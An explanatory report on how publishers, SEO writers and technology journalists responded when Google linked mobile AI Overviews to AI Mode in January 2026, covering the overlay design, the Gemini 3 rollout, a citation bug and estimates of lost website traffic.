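# How publishers and search marketers reacted when Google linked AI Overviews to AI Mode

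## What are AI Overviews and AI Mode, and why do their links matter to publishers?

Google Search gives two kinds of AI-written answer. An AI Overview is a summary that Google shows on the results page for some searches, usually at the top, with links to sources. AI Mode answers in a chat and takes follow-up questions. On 27 January 2026 Google connected the two on phones, so that tapping "Show more" on an AI Overview opened a screen over the search results, where users could type a question and continue in AI Mode. Publishers and search marketers said this would reduce visits to websites. Google said people in its tests preferred a search that flows into a conversation.

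### How Google makes an AI Overview

Google keeps an index, a stored catalogue of pages that its software has visited. When somebody searches, Google's ranking systems pick pages from the index and put them in order. The unpaid links in that list are called organic results.

An AI Overview starts from the same index. According to Google's guide for website owners, the ranking systems first retrieve relevant, up-to-date pages, and a language model then writes a response from the information in them, with clickable links to supporting pages. This process, called retrieval-augmented generation or grounding, is meant to keep the model from answering from memory alone. The model is a customised version of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, according to Google's public background paper *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). A link in or beside the answer is called a citation.

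The model also writes its own searches, a process Google calls "query fan-out". In an example from Google's guide, a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model may also search for the best herbicides for lawns, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. A page about herbicides can therefore be cited even if the person didn't mention herbicides.

The sites cited in an AI Overview can differ considerably from the organic results on the same screen. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Of the domains that the AI Overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Most searchers will see no link to those sites other than the citation. Fan-out is a likely reason for the difference, but outsiders cannot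 check because Google publishes too little about how it selects sources.

Readers can also use citations to check the summaries. Xu and colleagues compared 98,020 claims from the summaries with the cited pages and found that the pages did not support 11.0% of them. In most of those cases, the text that the researchers could retrieve did not address the claim, but 4.1% of all claims contradicted the cited pages.

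Google shows an AI Overview only when its systems determine that one would be especially helpful. Xu and colleagues got one for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of other searches. Searchers cannot turn the feature off, but according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, they can select a "Web" filter after searching to see only text links.

### How AI Mode differs

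Google introduced AI Mode in March 2025 as an opt-in experiment, at first only for subscribers to one of its paid plans. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining AI Mode* that it has its own tab beside Images, Videos and Shopping. It answers in prose, where a normal search gives a ranked list. AI Mode also relies heavily on fan-out, in which Google's systems divide the question into subtopics, search for all of them at once and combine what they find into one answer with links.

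The bigger difference is that people can continue the exchange in AI Mode. In Google's example, someone asks AI Mode to compare cats and dogs, then asks "Which one lives longer?" AI Mode carries over the context, so its answer is still about cats and dogs. Google uses "follow-up question" to mean a further question of this sort, typed after reading an AI Overview. Queries in AI Mode are also about three times as long as traditional searches, according to figures from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Kanchwala reported in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* in October 2026.

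An AI Overview sits on top of an ordinary results page, so a site that ranks third for a question still appears further down whether or not the overview cites it. AI Mode has no ordinary results page underneath, so a site generally needs a citation to be visible at all, although Google notes on its help page that AI Mode sometimes gives a set of web links when confidence in an AI response is low. A site cited in an AI Overview may not be cited in AI Mode, because Google expects the two products to produce different answers and links for the same query.

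### One search on a phone, before the change

If someone typed the lawn question into a phone in the autumn of 2025 and Google chose to show an AI Overview, a shortened version appeared at the top of the page with a "Show more" button at the bottom. Tapping the button loaded the rest of the text in place, along with a carousel of citations (a row of source cards to swipe through). The searcher stayed on the results page and could read the longer summary, open one of the sources or scroll down to the organic results.

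Until the January launch, people opened AI Mode separately, by tapping a dedicated button under the search bar, according to Thurrott's *Google's AI Overviews In Search Now Let Mobile Users Ask Follow-Up Questions*. Someone who read the lawn summary and wondered whether the herbicide was safe for a dog could ask in AI Mode or type a new search, which brought up a new page of results.

The description of the old button comes from Search Engine Roundtable's *Test* (2025), a short post of 6 October by Barry Schwartz, who runs the site and reports on small changes to Google's pages almost daily. He described the old button because Google was testing a different version, in which "Show more" opened AI Mode directly instead of showing the extra text and citations. Schwartz called this "obviously not great for publishers".

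The old behaviour seems to have continued on desktop computers for some months after the January change. In March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues used a crawler that identified itself to Google as Chrome on a Mac, and it still clicked "Show more" to expand the full summary.

### How a click becomes income

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which regulates Google's search business there, uses "publisher" in its *Fair ranking CR final decision* to mean everyone who makes content available on the web. The term therefore covers a national newspaper, a one-person recipe blog and a shop with an advice page. These publishers have few other sources of search traffic because Google handles more than 90% of general searches in the UK, according to the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026).

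Many of these sites depend on display advertising, the banners and boxes around an article. Advertisers pay for views or clicks, so the publisher earns nothing from a searcher who reads Google's summary of an article without opening the page. Xu and colleagues found display ads on at least 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cited. Google's own search ads still appeared on the same results pages as AI Overviews, sometimes above them.

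Search visits take longer to turn into subscriptions. A reader who arrives from a search may come back a few times and eventually sign up. Google also connects search visits with subscriptions and sales in its guide for website owners, suggesting that people who arrive through AI features may be more inclined to subscribe or buy something.

Two measures come up often in this debate. The click-through rate is the share of a link or page's appearances in search that lead to a click. A zero-click search is one where the user doesn't click through to any outside website, so it describes the whole search rather than one link or page.

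An invented example shows how they connect to money. Suppose people type the lawn question 100,000 times in a month, and a gardening site appears in the organic results every time. If 4,000 of those appearances lead to a click on the site, its click-through rate is 4%. If 55,000 of the searches lead to no click on any outside site, 55% of the searches are zero-click. In the remaining 41,000, people click only on other websites.

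If the site earns $15 in advertising per thousand visits and one visitor in 200 takes out a $5 monthly subscription, its 4,000 visits bring in $60 from ads and 20 new subscribers worth $100 a month. If the click-through rate falls to 3%, the site gets 3,000 visits, which bring in $45 from ads and 15 new subscribers worth $75 a month. That one-point drop cuts the page's income by a quarter, although the article costs the same to write.

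The sum holds only if every visit is worth the same, which Google disputes. It has argued since at least March 2025 that clicks from pages with AI Overviews are higher quality because those visitors tend to spend more time on the site. This could make up some of the loss. To keep its 20 new subscribers on 3,000 visits, the gardening site would need one visitor in 150 to sign up instead of one in 200, which is possible. Lost advertising revenue would be harder to recover unless those visitors also opened more pages.

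Real cases can be much worse than the invented one. Xu and colleagues cite the music site Stereogum, which blamed AI Overviews for a 70% loss of advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D, which shut down after AI Overviews were introduced and its traffic fell 90%. These are extreme examples, and the declines may have had other causes too. Controlled measurements of lost clicks are a better guide to the typical site.

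### Who the critics are

Publishers have the plainest stake, since the missing visits are theirs.

The other critics work in search engine optimisation (SEO), which means making pages easier to find in search engines. Consultants sell this work to website owners, and trade writers such as Schwartz report on it. Owners pay consultants because a high place in the organic results brings clicks, so the fees are harder to justify if it brings fewer. Trade sites are also publishers and could lose visitors themselves.

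Their interests do not all align, though. Upheaval at Google gives trade writers something to report and consultants something new to sell. There is already a market for "answer engine optimisation" and "generative engine optimisation", services that promise to get clients into AI answers. Google tells site owners to ignore many of these tricks, such as creating special text files for AI systems or cutting articles into tiny pieces, and maintains that ordinary SEO still works.

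These people post screenshots and videos of a change within days, often before Google has announced anything, and their reports are usually specific. But a screenshot shows only what one person saw on one phone. When Schwartz first reported the October 2025 test, he could not reproduce it himself and relied on recordings from two other people in the trade. Such recordings are good evidence that a design exists, but not of how many people see it or what they do next.

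### How many people use them

Google's figures show that both products are very large. In May 2026, AI Overviews had 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had about 1 billion, according to Cai (2026), reporting on Pichai's speech at Google's annual developer conference. AI Overviews had "more than a billion" users in March 2025. Search Engine Journal reported that AI Mode had over 75 million daily users, based on Google's results for the third quarter of 2025. Comparing the two AI Mode figures is not a reliable measure of growth, because the earlier one counts daily users and the later one counts anyone who used the product at least once in the month.

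In July 2026, Pichai (2026) again said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode had more than 1 billion monthly users. He added that AI features in Search were sending "billions of clicks" to websites every week. He did not say how many clicks the same searches would have produced without those features, which publishers would want to know.

Outside firms try to estimate what share of searches the two products account for. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reported at the end of July that AI Overviews appeared on about 43% of queries in data from Similarweb, a web traffic firm, and about 48% in data from Semrush, which sells SEO tools. Xu and colleagues had found only 13.7% that spring. The gap is understandable because their sample consisted of trending searches, most of them not phrased as questions, and Google tends to hold AI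 Overviews back on breaking news. The share was also rising during the year.

AI Mode accounted for a much smaller share of searches, 6.8% in Similarweb's data for October 2026, according to *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026). Even nine months after the January change, far more searches showed an AI Overview than took place in AI Mode, so any button leading from an AI Overview to AI Mode had a very large potential audience.

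## What did Google change about the "Show more" button in January 2026?

Since 27 January 2026, tapping "Show more" on a phone has opened an overlay on top of the search results instead of lengthening the AI Overview in place. In a May 2025 study of 70 people, 88% tapped the button to see the rest of a summary, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). People may read more when researchers are watching, so the everyday share could be lower.

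### From the first sighting to the launch

The first recordings of the new behaviour appeared over the weekend of 4 and 5 October 2025, when someone called Harpreet posted a video on X. Brodie Clark, an SEO consultant, also recorded it. Search Engine Roundtable described this version as jumping straight into AI Mode. Google ran the test several more times before announcing the change, according to Schwartz in *Google tests pushing searchers from AI Overviews with follow up questions*.

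On 1 December Robby Stein, vice president of product for Google Search, wrote on X that Google was starting to test a way into AI Mode from the results page "on mobile, globally". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Officially Tests Blending AI Mode Into AI Overviews* (2025) quoted his reasoning: "You shouldn't have to think about where or how to ask your question." PPC Land noted that Google did not disclose what share of users would see the test. In *Google Search adding seamless transition from AI Overviews to AI Mode*, Li reported that 9to5Google, a site that covers Google's products, could not find the new design on the accounts it checked.

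Michael Jarrett saw the design on 26 January and found it confusing, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bad News* (2026). Google launched it the next day, so he may have seen either another test or the start of the rollout.

Stein announced the launch in *Just ask anything*, a short Google blog post about two changes. Google made Gemini 3 the default model for AI Overviews, and people on phones could now use the route into AI Mode that it had been testing. He gave no figures for the preference Google said it had found in its tests. The post mentions neither the "Show more" button nor the overlay, which may be why descriptions of them differ.

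The global rollout again had limits. Thurrott reported that people in France didn't get the feature because neither AI Overviews nor AI Mode was available there yet. Google also didn't say whether every AI Overview would offer follow-up questions, according to The Keyword, a technology news site.

The launch did not change AI Overviews on computers, although Google began testing a similar design there in April. AI Overviews on computers already had a button near the bottom labelled "Dive deeper in AI Mode", according to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overview summaries now let you ask follow-up questions on mobile*. Li described the same shortcut at the end of expanded AI Overviews, without specifying the device. So summaries already linked to AI Mode before January, but the change made the path much harder to miss on a phone, because everyone who expanded the summary now also saw a box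 for asking another question.

### What happens after each tap

If the person with the weedy lawn had searched on a phone in February 2026, they would still have seen a shortened AI Overview first, and they could have scrolled past it to the organic results without tapping "Show more."

Tapping "Show more" opened the overlay, which Google calls the "detailed view" on its help page. It contained the full AI Overview and a text box labelled "Ask anything". People could read the rest of the summary without typing anything.

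If they typed "Is it safe for dogs?", Google moved them into AI Mode, which kept the context of the lawn search.

To return to the results page, where the AI Overview still appeared, users tapped a small X at the top right of the overlay. Google's help page also lists a gesture to do this, a long press followed by a swipe inward from either side of the screen.

The old design kept readers on the results page, so they didn't need a way back. Readers can close the new overlay with one tap, but they have to realise that the results are still underneath. Google published no figures in its launch post on how many people return to the results.

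The change also affected people who wanted sources rather than more text. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that in spring 2025, an AI Overview on a phone might show no sources until the user tapped "Show more". On a page with that design, anyone who tapped the button to check the sources after the January 2026 launch would also have covered the search results.

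### Which tap opens AI Mode?

Published accounts disagree on whether "Show more" itself opens AI Mode or only the follow-up question does. Li wrote at the launch, in *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer*, that tapping the button to finish reading takes people to "AI Mode's chat interface". Schwartz had similarly warned that the button in the December test would take searchers to a detailed AI answer instead of loading more sources and details.

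According to Google's help page, "Show more" opens the detailed view, and typing a question there then leads to AI Mode. Android Authority described the same order, with the full AI Overview appearing first and AI Mode starting only after a second question. The Keyword also gave this order when describing a demonstration that Google had shared. Google's launch post is consistent with it too, since it describes people asking a follow-up question and then jumping into AI Mode.

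Search Engine Roundtable has published both versions. The day after the launch, Schwartz wrote that the follow-up question takes people into AI Mode. In April, the site's *Google Testing Jumping To AI Mode Directly From AIOs ON DESKTOP* (2026) described the January button as leading directly to AI Mode. By August, the site had returned to the first version. Its *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026) said that people had needed to click "Show more" to see the full AI Overview. That article covered a further change, in which Google expands some AI Overviews without a tap.

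Some of this is probably loose wording, and some may come from real differences between versions. The button in the October recordings skipped the longer summary altogether, and a reporter who had followed the tests could easily describe the launched button the same way.

The two-step account has better support for the version that Google launched. The help page explains how to use the finished feature, and its instructions would fail at the first step if "Show more" did something else. The other sites' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they relied partly on Google's announcement and demonstration.

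Li's description is still a fair account of how the overlay looks. Much like AI Mode, it fills the screen and has a chat box. When Clark found a similar screen on a computer in April, Search Engine Roundtable called it "an AI Mode-like environment". Later that month Google tested a button labelled "Enter AI Mode", and Schwartz welcomed the wording as "exactly what the button does" in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Enter AI Mode Button For AI Overviews* (2026). But a label tested three months later is weak evidence about the January button.

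The distinction matters most for counting AI Mode users. Google doesn't explain in its launch post or help page whether it counts every tap on "Show more" as a use of AI Mode or only follow-up questions. Counting every tap would make the user figures considerably less meaningful, because they would include people who only wanted to finish reading a summary. The distinction matters less to publishers, because the organic results are out of sight after the first tap either way.

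### The new model arrived on the same day

Gemini 3 is a family of models that includes a large version called Pro and a faster one called Flash. It reached Google Search in stages:

- On 18 November 2025 Google introduced Gemini 3 Pro in AI Mode for paying subscribers in the United States. It promised to send the hardest questions in both AI Mode and AI Overviews to the new model "in the coming weeks".
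- In December Google began using Gemini 3 Flash in AI Mode, according to Search Engine Land's *Some Google AI Overviews now use Gemini 3 Pro*.
- On 16 January 2026 Stein announced that Gemini 3 Pro was writing AI Overviews on complex topics, in English, for subscribers to two paid plans.
- On 27 January Gemini 3 became the default for AI Overviews worldwide.

Google probably started using Gemini 3 in AI Overviews later than November, the date given in Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*. Google said in its November post that this was still to come, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Powered By Gemini 3 Pro For Complex Queries* (2026) reported that Google had edited its November statement to limit the model to AI Mode. The date makes no difference for most searchers, because their AI Overviews ran on earlier Gemini models until the end of January.

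The new model writes the summary and influences which pages it cites on both phones and computers, while the new button determines what a phone user sees after a tap. Either change could reduce a website's visits. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Now Powered By Gemini 3* warned at the launch that a change of model can alter which pages get cited.

A bug made the effects even harder to separate. Soon after the launch, SEO specialists noticed AI Overviews with no sources, which Google said was due to a bug it was working to fix. SE Ranking, an SEO software company, had been tracking AI Overviews for 100,000 search terms in the United States. *Gemini 3 and a Google bug left 1 in 10 AI Overviews* (Khromova, 2026) compares SE Ranking's data from 5 and 29 January. *Gemini 3 impact on AI Overviews* (Deda, 2026) reports a repeat of the measurement in February, after the fix.

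| | 5 January | 29 January, with the bug | February, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with an AI Overview | 60.85% | 55.21% | 59.73% |
| AI Overviews without sources | 0.11% | 10.63% | 1.27% |
| Average sources per AI Overview | 11.55 | 12.1 | 15.22 |

In the late January figures, Gemini 3 appeared to have made AI Overviews less common and left one in ten without sources. Most of that apparent change disappeared once Google fixed the bug. The number of different websites cited also seemed to fall by 14%, but in February it was 9.3% higher than before the launch.

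Some changes lasted. By February, 42.4% of the domains that AI Overviews had cited on 5 January were no longer in the data. Nearly all of them had few citations, and only one was among the 500 most-cited domains. Deda attributes this turnover to Gemini 3, but some of it would probably have happened anyway, since pages and rankings change all the time. SE Ranking also collected data in November and December 2025, which could show how many domains drop out when the model stays the same, but neither article gives that figure.

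SE Ranking counted only the sources in the panel to the right of an AI Overview in the desktop layout, so these numbers don't measure the overlay either.

A gardening site that lost visits in February 2026 therefore had at least three possible explanations. Readers might have opened the overlay and never returned to the results, the new model might have cited another site, or the bug might have removed the site's link for a couple of weeks. Comparing phones with computers would help, because the model changed on both but the overlay launched only on phones. If the site's clicks from Google fell by 8% on computers and 14% on phones, the extra six points would be a rough estimate of the overlay's effect. This assumes that clicks on both would otherwise have changed by the same percentage, which is doubtful if the site's phone visitors search for different things than its computer visitors.

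General research on AI Overviews can't fill this gap. Chapekis and colleagues recorded people's browsing in March 2025, ten months before the launch. A later randomised experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen did not test the phone design. Its 1,065 participants used Chrome on desktop computers, according to PPC Land.

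## Who objected, and what did they fear?

Most of the people who objected while Google was testing and launching the new design were SEO consultants and trade writers. They feared that readers would stay inside Google's AI answers and that websites would get fewer visits. Nobody had traffic figures for the overlay yet, so the critics based their arguments on how it worked.

### Barry Schwartz, from October to February

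Schwartz thought the design was bad for publishers from the start, but in October 2025 he objected only mildly. "I am not sure I like this but hey, Google is always testing," he wrote at the end of his first post.

Schwartz was more definite in December, after Stein confirmed the test. He wrote on Search Engine Roundtable that he could not see how it would avoid reducing clicks to websites, because AI Mode would give searchers a fuller answer and less reason to leave Google. Google had said it was working on ways to encourage clicks, but he couldn't see how the test would help with that. He also took Stein's remark that people shouldn't have to think about where to ask as a hint that Google wanted AI Mode to become the default, although Google had told him it didn't. He was a little more careful in his Search Engine Land article, which called fewer clicks "likely" and told site owners to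 be aware of the possible effect on their traffic.

In the "Bad News" article of 28 January 2026, Schwartz wrote "no doubt" where he had earlier written "likely". He also had a new reason, that the overlay covered the search results and people had to find a small X to get back to them. He was sarcastic about Google's tests, writing on Search Engine Roundtable that if searchers like it, "who cares about the impact to content creators and the web ecosystem."

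In his monthly report for Search Engine Roundtable in early February, he described the switch as "resulting in less traffic for publishers and site owners". He presented the prediction as something that had already happened, without traffic data to support it. This may be loose wording in a long summary, but a reader who saw only that report would reasonably think somebody had measured a loss.

His readers were interested. Search Engine Roundtable shows a number beside each headline, apparently the count of comments. It was 84 for "Bad News" and between zero and four for other stories from the same morning. The October post reached 94, but the December post, about the same design, had one. These numbers are a poor guide to how many site owners agreed with him.

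### What other people in the trade said

Lily Ray, who leads SEO strategy and research at the marketing agency Amsive, posted about the test on LinkedIn on 2 December. Her first concern was that many people who tapped "Ask anything" would be confused, because they would think they were going back to ordinary search results, according to PPC Land (2025).

Ray also speculated about Google's motives: "I think they're making traditional search harder to use so AI Mode feels seamless." PPC Land supported this by pointing to crowded phone results, where ads could fill the top of the screen and organic results were a long scroll away. Anyone with a phone can check the crowding, but the motive is a guess, since Google earns money from those ads and would have a reason to show them even without AI Mode.

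Ray did welcome the more visible link cards that Google introduced in its AI answers in February, writing that she was "REALLY hoping it sticks", as Search Engine Journal reported. She also spotted the bug that left some AI Overviews without sources, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Bug Removes Links & Citations* (2026).

Michael Jarrett's complaint, made the day before the launch, was also about confusion. This is a separate problem from lost traffic, because a confused person might close the overlay and return to the websites, or might give up and settle for the summary.

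In the 1 February issue of her newsletter, SEOFOMO's *The Latest in SEO & AI Search* (2026), SEO consultant Aleyda Solis introduced Schwartz's launch report with the line "I guess we can expect even less traffic from AIO's now". Her prediction went out to about 41,000 readers, but she gave no evidence for it beyond Schwartz's report.

Solis preferred Scout, an AI answer engine Yahoo had just launched, to both ChatGPT and AI Mode. Scout put links in its answers from the first paragraph and often showed a highlighted "Read More" button leading to the most relevant source. Solis hoped that designers at Google and OpenAI would take note. So she objected to designs that gave websites too little room, not to AI answers themselves.

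Matt Southern, a news writer at Search Engine Journal, was more cautious. He wrote in the publication's *SEO Pulse* that someone who saw a site cited in an AI Overview might once have clicked through to it, but could now ask a follow-up question and stay in AI Mode. He thought this "may reduce" a site's chances of a visit even if Google kept citing it. In his launch report for the same publication, he had described a longer pattern in which each update made it easier to stay within Google's AI answers.

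The concern also reached people outside SEO. The market research firm eMarketer warned in *Google expands AI Overviews, deepening zero-click search behavior* that zero-click searches could turn into zero-click sessions, in which someone researches a whole topic without leaving Google. In December, Skift's *Google's Latest Test Could Erode Travel Search Referrals Even More* raised the same concern for travel companies. In its example, someone searches for Paris in April and ends up reshaping the trip in a chat with Google. Travel sites might once have hoped for several visits from that person.

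### How the argument works

Between them, the critics argued that websites get fewer visits because a fuller answer gives people less reason to click, the overlay covers the links they might have clicked, and each follow-up question keeps them at Google longer.

Schwartz's prediction about how people would respond to fuller answers is reasonable, but he made it in December about a button that he expected to open AI Mode. In the version Google launched, people who only want to finish reading the summary don't get an extra AI Mode answer, so his argument applies much better to people who type another question.

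The critics' best-supported claim is that the overlay covers the results, because anyone can see that it does. Some people presumably won't bother to close it, but others would never have scrolled down to the organic results anyway, and a person who wants a website can click the X to close it.

Google answers follow-up questions in AI Mode, but whether a website loses a visit as a result depends on what the person would otherwise have done. The owner of the weedy lawn, for example, might ask whether a herbicide is safe for a dog. A vet's website may have lost a visit if the owner would otherwise have run a new search and opened it. If the owner would not have searched again, no site has lost anything, and a site that AI Mode cites might gain a reader. eMarketer assumes the first case, since it describes AI Mode replacing a series of searches that used to send people to several sites.

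In January, the last step in the critics' argument, fewer visits to websites, was still only a prediction. None of these critics estimated the size of the loss, which depends heavily on numbers that only Google had. In the invented lawn example, 45,000 of the 100,000 searches led to a click on an outside website. Suppose that 40,000 searchers tapped "Show more", and that 10,000 of them would have visited a site under the old design. If the overlay stopped one in five of those 10,000, websites would lose 2,000 of the 45,000 visits, or about 4%. If it stopped one in a hundred, they would lose 100 visits, or about 0.2%. Clicks on links inside AI Mode would make up for some of either loss.

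Schwartz could therefore be right that clicks would fall, even if most individual sites never noticed. His "no doubt" was too strong for what he knew in January, and Southern's "may reduce" fits the evidence better.

### Publishers were talking about something else

The launch-week reports from Search Engine Roundtable, Search Engine Journal, PPC Land and the technology sites quote no publishers or publishers' trade bodies on the new button, though some may have complained elsewhere. The named objections came from people who work in or write about search marketing. They discussed publishers but mostly did not speak on their behalf. Schwartz is a partial exception because he runs a publication himself.

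PPC Land wrote in December that publishers "expressed concerns" about the test, but it named none of them. It cited a complaint that independent publishers had filed with the European Commission on 30 June 2025. They filed it three months before anyone reported seeing the design, so the complaint was about Google's AI summaries in general.

Publishers also had a bigger Google story to respond to that week. On 28 January the CMA opened a consultation on requirements that would let them keep their work out of AI Overviews without disappearing from search, and Google announced that it was exploring such a control. Southern quoted one publisher in his weekly summary, David Skok of the news site The Logic, who was welcoming the consultation. Skok's comments don't show what he thought about "Show more".

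The closest thing to an early publisher-side view came from Tom Critchlow, an executive at Raptive, which manages advertising for independent websites. On 5 November 2025, weeks before Google confirmed the test, he predicted that Google would do "something radical" early in the new year that looked like merging AI Mode and AI Overviews, according to PPC Land. He was close on the timing and the direction. PPC Land does not report him objecting to the change.

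The publishers' trade press paid more attention in May, after Google announced further changes to search. Even then, *What Google's expanded AI features mean for publishers* (Brooker, 2026) attributed the warning about lost visits to SEO experts, while Digiday's *Media Briefing* described publishers' own fears about AI Mode.

### How the technology press covered the launch

Most technology sites treated the change as a convenience. Engadget, Thurrott and Li repeated Google's statement that people in its tests preferred the new flow. None of them discussed visits to websites or asked how Google had tested this.

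TechRadar's *Google Search gets smarter AI Overviews with Gemini 3* was the most enthusiastic. Its writer, Eric Hal Schwartz, liked being able to continue "with minimal friction" and without rewriting the question. His main reservation was accuracy. He compared the new search to having a chef cook a fish dinner to order, "even if the fish is occasionally made of rubber." He also overstated Google's claim. Google had written only that people "prefer an experience that flows naturally into a conversation", but Schwartz wrote that people naturally wanted these conversations and would otherwise have been "hitting a wall" after the first answer.

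Android Central's *Google now turns search on mobile into a conversation* had taken a similar view of the December test, calling it a "smoother handoff". Windows Report's *Google Search Now Allows You to Jump from AI Overviews* acknowledged that opinions of AI Overviews tended to be negative, but presented follow-up questions as a fix for summaries that gave people no way to continue.

A few reporters did notice that links were becoming less important in search. Hart (2026) wrote in a report for The Verge, *Google Search now lets you ask AI Overviews follow-up questions*, that Google was making search "less about links and more about AI". Ars Technica's *AI Overviews gets upgraded to Gemini 3* described Google as "pushing AI Mode even harder", though it also welcomed a more accurate model. Android Authority came closest to the SEO critics, noting that people now had less need to leave Google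 for other sites. It considered this convenient for quick, low-stakes questions and reminded readers to check anything important.

The angriest article from outside the trade appeared on a small blog and objected on behalf of users. Android Sage's *AI Mode Is Now Replacing Google Search* (2026) called the change "even more annoying for the end user" and claimed that people would see no direct website links after tapping. That claim contradicts what Google said in its announcement, where it promised "prominent links".

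### Who stood to gain

Google makes money from advertising and was preparing to sell more of it around AI answers. Philipp Schindler, its chief business officer, said in October 2025 that Google was testing ads in AI Mode. He said AI features were also increasing the number of searches, including commercial ones, and so "creating more opportunities for monetization", according to PPC Land. Few ads were visible around AI answers in November, when the search intelligence company Adthena found 13 inside AI Overviews across 25,000 results pages. But Google had an obvious reason to want people to spend more time in AI Mode, whatever users preferred in its tests.

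The critics had their own interests. Schwartz owns RustyBrick, a web consulting firm, and Semrush owns Search Engine Land, which published his December warning. Semrush also sponsored both Solis's newsletter and Schwartz's Search Engine Roundtable video that week, with messages promoting its research into which brands AI answers mention most. A company that sells this kind of tracking can benefit when site owners worry about AI answers, even if their traffic turns out fine. The critics may still be right about the overlay, but people in their trade have little reason to play down the danger.

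eMarketer's advice also pointed towards new marketing work. It suggested that becoming a trusted source for AI answers could matter more to brands than visits, and cited a figure from the marketing agency NP Digital that 64.6% of American marketers were already working on their visibility in AI Overviews or exploring how to improve it.

The technology sites had much the same stake in search traffic as other publishers. Android Authority, Android Central and TechRadar all asked readers, in these same articles, to make them a "preferred source" on Google. But their reporters were writing for phone users, and covered the button as a phone feature.

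## Does the new screen hide sources?

The overlay covers the organic results. It probably doesn't remove the citations from an AI Overview, although the version Google tested in October 2025 skipped them. Some AI answers in 2026 had no citations, but that was a fault in the answers themselves, and it also affected people on computers, where the overlay didn't exist.

These problems are easy to confuse because each leaves a reader with fewer links on the screen. In its launch post, Google promised "prominent links to continue exploring", and whether it kept that promise depends on which links are meant.

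### The organic results underneath

The old "Show more" button also moved the organic results out of sight, because the longer summary pushed them further down the page.

The two designs differ most at the end of the summary. In the old design, a reader who kept scrolling reached the organic results even without looking for them. In the overlay, the reader has to decide to go back, so websites are most likely to lose readers who hadn't planned to visit a website but would have clicked on something interesting as they scrolled.

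Google could have connected the two products without covering the results. When it tested a similar button on computers in April, people could still scroll to the ordinary results, according to The Keyword. The AI Overviews that Google began expanding automatically in August leave the results on the page but push them "way down", as Search Engine Roundtable put it.

The overlay's citations only partly make up for the results it covers, because many link to other sites. Deda found that 19% of the sources in AI Overviews were also among the top ten organic results. Xu and colleagues found about 70% of the cited domains on the first page, but they compared whole domains rather than individual pages. By either measure, a gardening site could rank fourth for the weedy lawn question and have no link in the overlay.

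### The row of citations

Schwartz complained in Search Engine Roundtable in October 2025, partly because the test skipped the citation carousel. The version Google launched was milder than the test, since its overlay still contains the full summary.

What happened to the carousel is less clear, because the launch reports focused on the new text box and didn't compare the citations before and after. Later recordings show that phone users could still reach citations in both products, but only by tapping. Gagan Ghotra, an SEO consultant, noted that tapping a citation in the text brought up a vertical list of links. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google was testing a replacement at the time, a row of swipeable cards at the bottom of the screen.

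If the overlay relies on those small markers in the text, readers now need one more tap to reach sources than in the old design, which showed the cards as soon as the summary expanded. That would hurt publishers, but much less than Schwartz feared in October.

The overlay did not make sources harder to see for readers who never tapped "Show more". In the spring 2025 design that Chapekis and colleagues illustrated, the shortened summary already hid the sources on some phones, months before anyone saw the overlay.

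### AI Overviews that lost their links

On 4 February 2026, Lily Ray posted screenshots of AI Overviews with no citations or links. Khromova describes layouts where internal links and large YouTube elements had replaced sources. Rajan Patel, Google's vice president of engineering for Search, replied within hours: "Thanks for flagging, this is a bug and we're working on a fix." Schwartz still saw links when he checked, and Search Engine Roundtable reported that the bug did not affect everyone or every search.

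The bug was at least six days old by then, because SE Ranking had already recorded missing sources on 29 January. The date of the fix is uncertain. Deda puts it in early February, but Khromova was still waiting for it on 11 February.

A missing citation is worse for a publisher than a covered search result, because a reader can close the overlay to see the results again but cannot recover a citation that Google never displayed. The overlay cannot have caused the missing citations, though, because SE Ranking found that sources were missing in the desktop layout, and the new button had launched only on phones.

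### How many sources went missing

SE Ranking's study gives the best idea of how common the bug was. On 29 January, about one in ten of the AI Overviews in the study had no source panel. The company divided its search terms evenly among 20 subjects such as pets, insurance and travel.

The starting figure, 0.11% on 5 January, looks too low. AI Overviews appeared for 60.85% of the 100,000 terms that day, or 60,850, and Khromova reports that 60,498 of them had sources. That leaves 352 without sources, or about 0.6%. The same calculation for 29 January gives exactly her figure of 10.63%.

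This hardly changes the size of the bug, but it does change the rate that remained afterwards. Deda suggests that the February figure of 1.27% could be the new norm, at more than ten times the old rate, but it may be only about twice the old rate.

Khromova also broke down the AI Overviews that did have sources by how many they had:

| Sources in the panel | 5 January | 29 January |
|---|---|---|
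| 1 to 5 | 6.07% | 12.63% |
| 6 to 10 | 46.15% | 38.63% |
| 11 to 15 | 30.75% | 19.49% |
| 16 to 20 | 8.46% | 15.32% |
| 21 to 25 | 5.60% | 10.48% |
| 26 to 30 | 2.29% | 3.01% |
| More than 30 | 0.68% | 0.45% |

She calls this a split between answers with very few sources and answers with many. That is a bit strong, since 6 to 10 sources was still the most common range by a wide margin, but answers with five sources or fewer became twice as common. Deda doesn't repeat the breakdown for February, so it's unclear whether these thinly sourced answers went away with the bug. She reports that the average number of sources was higher in February than in early January in all 20 subjects, with increases ranging from 6.1% in insurance to 75.9% in sports and exercise.

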